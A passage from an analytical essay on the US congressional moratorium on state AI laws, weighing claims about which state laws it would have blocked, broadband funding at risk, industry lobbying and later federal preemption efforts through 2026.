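Some supporters worried as much about a single powerful state as about 50 different ones. An op-ed in The Washington Times (2024) argued that AI development is "plainly interstate commerce" and that the Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate it. In *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on "AI at a Crossroads"*, Thierer complained in September 2025 that one or two large states could force companies nationwide to comply with "the most aggressive regulatory baseline".

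Branch described the same process in his op-ed as reassurance, since a company would need only one version of its product. Thierer thought it meant that California legislators would govern people in Texas who could not vote them out. By answering the cost objection this way, Branch concedes much of the supporters' complaint about who makes the rules.

Under a doctrine known as the dormant Commerce Clause, courts can already strike down a state law whose burden on interstate commerce clearly exceeds its local benefits, even if Congress has passed no law on the subject. This limit is loose, and in 2023 the Supreme Court upheld a California ban on selling pork from cruelly confined pigs. The Court reasoned that farmers elsewhere could adopt California's standard for all their pigs, raise some separately for California, or stop selling there. Perault and Ramaswamy replied that small AI developers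 lack these choices because someone who releases an open-source model cannot realistically keep it out of New York.

But their remedy was narrower than the moratorium. They wanted Congress to govern the national AI market and states to police harmful uses within their borders, such as fraud and discrimination. The moratorium would have stopped states from enforcing most AI-specific laws, including those on harmful uses. Lichfield (2025), in *Why Both Sides Are Right—and Wrong—About A Moratorium on State AI Laws*, compared this to treating speed limits like rules on what cars Ford may build. He saw a case for pausing state rules on developers, but most state AI laws dealt with how people used the technology.

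Fu and Phillips-Robins found little sign in September 2025 that any state was about to set national policy. Colorado had passed a sweeping law, but Virginia's governor had vetoed a similar one and Texas had narrowed its own. Congress can also quickly override an outlier state law. Less than a month after Vermont's rule on labeling genetically modified food took effect, President Obama signed a law that replaced it with a weaker federal standard.

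### Competition with China

Cruz presented his proposal as necessary for American leadership in AI, and his committee promised in its summary to beat China. Frazier (2025), in *A Framework to Govern AI Innovation*, named Cruz and Jared Polis, Colorado's Democratic governor, among those worried about falling behind. Thierer had linked lighter regulation to national security in his June 2024 testimony to Congress's Joint Economic Committee, and at the 2025 House hearing he argued that a moratorium would help "ensure we win the global AI race".

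Branch called the AI race with China "manufactured" and wrote that there was "no evidence that consumer protection and global competitiveness are mutually exclusive". The moratorium's supporters needed to show only that state laws slowed American companies enough to matter in competition with Chinese ones, but they offered no estimate of that effect.

Branch went further in December 2025, arguing that the history of railroads, pharmaceuticals and social media showed that a lack of early rules "does not accelerate progress". Social media is an awkward example because American companies, whatever harm they did, came to dominate much of the world market with little regulation.

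*When it Comes to AI Policy, Congress Shouldn't Cut States off*, a reply to Frazier and Thierer on the New York State Senate's website, argued that China regulates AI at the national level far more than the United States does, and that this had not stopped it from catching up. The comparison suggests that a country can regulate AI and still compete. It doesn't settle the dispute over the patchwork of state laws, because the moratorium's supporters said American companies lacked a national rule.

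### A pause to make Congress act

Some supporters saw the moratorium as a step toward federal regulation. The American Innovators Network's *A Federal Pause on State AI Regulation Is the Pro-Innovation Path Forward* argued that a pause would give Congress time to write a national framework. The American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a conservative think tank, published the bolder argument that a moratorium would increase the pressure on Congress by removing an "escape hatch", since members could no longer avoid hard decisions by pointing to state regulation.

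Branch doubted that Congress would act and warned in his op-ed that "waiting is itself a policy choice". The history that Fu and Phillips-Robins collected supports a stronger reply. When California limited car emissions in the early 1960s, manufacturers at first argued that neither other states nor the federal government needed to follow. They asked for national standards only when New York, Pennsylvania and others began considering their own rules. Food companies similarly lobbied for federal nutrition labels in the late 1980s. In both cases, state laws gave the industry a reason to accept federal regulation. A ten-year moratorium would have removed that reason for AI companies.

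State pressure doesn't guarantee a federal law either. A year after the Senate vote, the latest attempt at one was still a draft, according to WLF (2026), a commentary from the Washington Legal Foundation.

Some critics of the patchwork wanted something between the moratorium and Branch's position. Ng conceded that ten years was "perhaps" too long and suggested a moratorium of about two years on only the most problematic proposals. O'Donoghue suggested starting where both sides largely agreed, by requiring companies to disclose their models' capabilities and safety practices and by protecting employees who report dangers.

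Fu and Phillips-Robins thought the case for federal rules was strongest for the development of large models, which companies build at great expense and sell nationwide. Branch's federal floor would still let states add their own requirements for these models. Developers would then probably follow the strictest large state, as he predicted, and California could still set the national rule in practice.

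## What the evidence shows on the disputed points

### Which state laws the moratorium would have blocked

Branch said on May 16, 2025 that the moratorium would leave "no lawsuits". Cruz said that laws not specific to technology, such as general consumer protection law, would be unaffected, according to Axios' *State AI pause heads for Senate floor showdown* (2025). Who was right depended mainly on the moratorium's exceptions for criminal law and generally applicable law.

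The House added the criminal exception after its committee consulted consumer protection groups. IAPP's *Proposed moratorium on state level AI regulation heads to US Senate* reports that, according to a spokesperson, the committee wanted states to keep enforcing laws on child sexual abuse material. The exception exempted only the criminal provisions of a law from the moratorium, and Cruz's committee dropped it in June.

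Lawyers disagreed about whether the exception for generally applicable law would have worked. Brody (2025), a civil rights lawyer, pointed out in *The Big Beautiful Bill Could Decimate Legal Accountability for Tech* that the House drafters had joined the exception's conditions with "and". To qualify, a civil law therefore had to both promote AI and treat it like everything else, which almost no law does. Contract law, for example, does nothing to promote AI, and most laws that do promote it give it special treatment. Brody also read "automated decision system" as "any meaningful use of a computer", and "enforce" as including private suits in state courts. On his reading, Branch was nearly right about lawsuits under state law.

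A court would probably not have gone as far as Brody's reading, which leaves the exception with almost nothing to exempt. MultiState's *Congressional AI Moratorium Faces Legislative Hurdles as States Push Back* expected general laws on discrimination, consumer protection and revenge porn to survive. "No lawsuits" was wrong on any reading, because the moratorium restricted only the states and people could still have sued under federal law. Federal law does have gaps, however. Brody noted that it does not stop a store from refusing to serve women, while most states' laws do.

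In *Federal Preemption of AI Regulation*, Haykel (2025), an analyst at the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, rated 16 state laws against the House text and the June 5 Senate draft. The group opposed the moratorium and has received funding from Open Philanthropy and the Omidyar Network, according to Lima-Strong (2025) in *The State AI Laws Likeliest To Be Blocked by a Moratorium*.

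| Chance of being blocked | State laws | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Likely (6) | Colorado's AI Act; Illinois laws on AI in employment decisions and video interviews; Utah's AI Policy Act; California laws on labeling AI content and disclosing training data | They put duties directly on those who build or use AI |
| Possible (8) | Texas's privacy law; Maine's limits on official use of facial recognition; children's online safety laws in New York, Connecticut and Utah; Wisconsin's rule on AI in political ads; Virginia's deepfake law; Tennessee's ELVIS Act | They may regulate AI only in part, or cover technology that may or may not fit the definitions |
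| Unlikely (2) | California and New Hampshire rules on state agencies' own use of AI | They don't appear to regulate AI in interstate commerce |

Half of the laws fell in the middle group, so even an opponent of the moratorium was unsure about them. Wisconsin requires a disclosure on political ads that use synthetic media, and Haykel thought a court might treat this as a rule about AI's output rather than AI itself. The outcome for Tennessee's ELVIS Act could depend on whether a court looked only at the 2024 amendment or at the state's whole publicity statute. Virginia makes it a crime to defraud or defame someone with a deepfake and lets the person depicted sue. The House text would have exempted the criminal provision but perhaps not the right to sue.

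Haykel chose the 16 laws as case studies, so the ratings don't show what share of all state AI laws the moratorium would have blocked. But they suggest that Public Citizen was too confident in describing around 200 laws and bills as protections that the moratorium would void. For instance, Branch's second fact sheet listed rules on how police use drones and robots. A state that limits its own police is in much the same position as California and New Hampshire were with their agencies, unless it also restricts contracts with outside suppliers, as Maine does.

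Cruz's assurance was too confident as well. In *AI Preemption and “Generally Applicable” Laws*, the Institute for Law & AI, a legal research group, found very little agreement among experts on what "generally applicable" means for AI, and no court decisions that clarify it much. The institute was sure only of the basic idea that such a law does not single out AI. California's SB 53 would therefore probably not qualify, because it imposes duties specifically on AI companies. But the institute could not say how courts would treat a law like the ELVIS Act, which never mentions AI although legislators plainly passed it because of AI.

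#### Utah's chatbot rule under the moratorium

Branch's fact sheet also listed rules that let consumers know when they are dealing with a chatbot. Utah's 2024 Artificial Intelligence Policy Act, for example, which had a Republican lead sponsor, requires businesses to disclose their use of generative AI to consumers in certain circumstances. This rule regulates an AI system, and the leading chatbots are sold across state lines, so the ban covers it unless an exception applies.

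The House's criminal exception doesn't cover the act, because the act relies on civil liability. The rule also doesn't meet the conditions for exempting civil laws. Its purpose is to inform consumers rather than to make AI easier to deploy. It imposes a substantive requirement, which the moratorium's text expressly defined to include civil liability. That requirement doesn't come from federal law, and it isn't generally applicable, because it applies only to AI.

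Utah had a better argument under the June 29 compromise, which exempted laws on unfair or deceptive practices. But the disclosure rule burdens only AI, and a company could easily have argued that this burden was disproportionate. If Utah had accepted the federal money, it would probably have had to stop enforcing the rule. It could still have sued under its general consumer protection law if a company's chatbot deceived customers, but it would have had to prove deception, which is harder than showing that a disclosure was missing.

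#### The burden test

Arnold and Bullock, both of the Institute for Law & AI, expected the ELVIS Act to fail the June 29 burden test because almost all of its burden would fall on AI companies. They thought facial recognition and data protection laws might lose their exemption too. This supports Branch's warning about the laws the deal was meant to protect, but not his claim about "every" state consumer protection law, since ordinary fraud laws would probably have passed the test.

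The test could still have weakened laws that would eventually have passed it. In *Two Byrd Rule Problems With the AI Moratorium*, Arnold and Bullock (2025) explained that companies could probably have enforced the moratorium themselves. A company that expected a state to sue it could have asked a federal court to declare the law unenforceable, or waited for the suit and used the moratorium as a defense. Courts had read similar wording in the Airline Deregulation Act as allowing private suits. A state might have had to defend an ordinary law for years before it could rely on the law.

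### How much broadband money was at risk

Branch's second fact sheet claimed the Senate moratorium would affect all $42.5 billion in BEAD funding "for states that currently have AI protections". Cantwell also said the whole fund was at stake. Cruz's office told Broadband Breakfast that the pause applied only to the new $500 million, and that the Congressional Budget Office had confirmed this.

Branch's claim fits Cruz's first draft best. Lima-Strong reported that Cruz released a memo with the draft saying it would keep broadband funds from states "strangling AI deployment with EU-style regulation". It is less clear whether the claim fits the June 25 revision. By then the Commerce Department had legally committed all the original BEAD money, with a share for each state, but states still needed federal approval before they could spend it on building networks.

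Under the revision, the pause applied to money that Commerce obligated after the bill became law, as Cruz said. But another clause let the department withdraw "grant funds" from any state that broke the pause, and that clause wasn't limited to new grants. Arnold and Bullock concluded that a state could lose its entire BEAD award if it took any of the $500 million and later broke the pause, even unintentionally. They thought a court would probably agree. The Daily Signal, a conservative outlet, read the clause the same way.

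Cruz's office eventually accepted much of this. On June 30 it maintained that states could lose existing BEAD funding only if they took the extra money, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Cruz, Cantwell Still at Odds on AI Moratorium and BEAD Funding* (2025). The Senate Commerce Committee's *Budget Reconciliation Title Section-by-Section* gives the budget office's estimate that the provision would raise spending by $500 million. That figure didn't settle the question either, because it measures cost, not how much money Commerce could take back.

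The new money would have been a poor bargain for a state with AI laws. Commerce would have had $475 million to distribute after setting aside $25 million for contract negotiations, or $9.5 million per state if split evenly among 50. To get that share, Utah would have risked its existing award of $317 million, more than 30 times as much. If the choice was really voluntary, many states would presumably have refused, and the moratorium would have done little to end the patchwork of state laws.

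Cantwell argued that states had no real choice. Cantwell, in *Impacts of Section 0012 AI Moratorium Provisions on BEAD Funding*, made two arguments about states that refused the new money:

- States had not yet committed their BEAD money to the companies that would build the networks. She read the text as blocking those payments until a state certified that it was complying with the pause.
- Commerce could withdraw a state's award and then grant it again, this time with the pause attached.

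Arnold and Bullock disagreed with her first reading because they thought the pause itself bound only states that accepted new obligations. They agreed that the second route was possible. For example, Commerce could withdraw an award for poor performance, and the state would have to accept the pause to get it back. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick added to the suspicion by posting that the bill "ends the chaos of 50 different state laws", which does not sound like a voluntary program.

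Much more than $500 million was at risk, as Branch and Cantwell said. But under the June 25 revision, having AI laws did not by itself put a state's award at risk. The risk was clear for states that took the new money, and for other states it depended on how aggressively Commerce used its powers.

### The lobbying record

Branch blamed the moratorium on Big Tech's lobbyists and money. The claim about lobbyists has support. The Financial Times reported in June 2025 that lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft were urging the Senate to pass the moratorium, which fits the Center for American Progress' account.

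In his December 2025 testimony, Branch cited a Public Citizen total of more than $764.5 million in political spending by large technology and electronics companies in 2024 and 2025. Over 75 percent went to Republican candidates, and 46 percent came from Elon Musk. The total shows that the industry had a great deal of political influence, but not how much it spent on the moratorium.

The total covers a presidential election that took place six months before House Republicans released the clause. Without Musk, it falls to about $413 million. Musk is also a poor example of a donor buying this provision, because in June 2025 he publicly attacked the budget bill that contained it, citing the bill's effect on the deficit. Federal lobbying reports don't show how much companies spent on the moratorium, because companies disclose their total spending for each quarter and the issues they lobbied on,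 but not their spending on each issue. The record supports the claim that large companies lobbied for the moratorium, but not any dollar figure for that lobbying.

The industry was divided over the moratorium. Anthropic's Dario Amodei opposed it even though it would have freed his company from state rules on advanced models. He objected mostly to its length. According to the Senate Commerce Committee, he believed AI could change the world fundamentally within two years, and that in ten years "all bets are off". Anthropic may also have had less to fear from state disclosure rules than some of its competitors, because it already published safety policies. Either way, Branch's phrase "Big Tech" describes the reported lobbying better than "the AI industry", which he named as the opponent when he celebrated the Senate vote.

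### The return of preemption

In 2025, Branch predicted that Congress would not soon pass a national standard and that its Republican leaders would try again to block state laws. His second fact sheet warned that Cruz was planning a bill to block those laws permanently.

Congressional Republicans tried again within five months. On November 20, 2025, they tried to add preemption to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defense bill that Congress almost always passes. On December 10, after the attempt had failed, Branch testified to the House Financial Services Committee that they had tried to "sneak in nearly identical" language. His comparison is hard to verify because the sponsors had not published their text when the Institute for Law & AI wrote about the attempt, and the institute only guessed that the language might resemble the moratorium.

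Branch then addressed a leaked draft of an executive order, describing a three-step strategy to freeze state enforcement through Congress, slip preemption into a must-pass bill, and finally override the states through the president. Trump signed the order the next day. It told the attorney general to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court. It also revived the link between broadband money and AI law, without a vote in Congress, by cutting off states with "onerous" AI laws from BEAD's non-deployment funds, the money left over after they have paid for their networks.

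Branch had warned that such an order would amount to "nationwide invalidation" of state protections, but that has not happened. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) argued after the signing that a president can send lawyers to court but cannot repeal a state law. Almost a year later, no court had ruled for the task force, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

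Pressure on the states may still have had an effect. The Justice Department and Musk's company xAI both sued over Colorado's AI Act, and in May 2026 Governor Jared Polis signed a weaker replacement before any court had ruled. The new law relies mainly on notices to consumers, and EPIC complained that it dropped many safety and testing requirements. The suits weren't the only cause, since Colorado had already postponed the original law. In July the Federal Trade Commission sought comment on a proposed policy statement under which federal rules would implicitly override laws like Colorado's where the two conflicted. EPIC replied that the commission had no authority to preempt state law.

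Congress moved more slowly. In March 2026 the White House asked it for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In June, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released their draft with its three-year preemption, and a safety group told Roll Call that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The two lawmakers introduced part of it on July 23 as the FRONTIER Act, according to Baeza Garcia (2026) in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of those 11 bills had reached the House floor by mid-September.

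Unlike the moratorium, the FRONTIER Act would create federal duties, which is the difference Branch cared about most. Developers of the most advanced models would have to publish information about them, manage their risks, report serious incidents and undergo independent audits, with requirements that depend on the developer's size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). In return, states could not impose new substantive obligations on developers for risk transparency, outside audits or incident reporting. They could still regulate businesses that use AI and protect minors, and generally applicable law would remain in force. Utah's chatbot rule, which applies to businesses that use AI, would be much more likely to survive under this bill than under the moratorium.

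Branch's first prediction has held so far, as Congress has not passed a national standard in the seventeen months since the Senate vote. If the moratorium had become law in its House form, states would have been unable to enforce most of their AI laws during that time, and the ban would have had more than eight years left. Supporters could reply that a ban would have forced Congress to act sooner, but nothing in the record since July 2025 can test that.

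The debate has moved toward Branch's position. On November 19, 2026, Trahan called for "floor preemption", which would preserve state laws more protective than the FRONTIER Act and preempt weaker ones. This is close to the federal floor that Branch proposed in May 2025. Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January 2027, and Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, thinks the change could bring a federal standard without ending the patchwork of state laws. Trump could still veto a bill that lets states go further. The sponsors would also have to settle who decides whether a state law is "more protective", and disputes over this could send companies and states back to court, much as the burden test would have.
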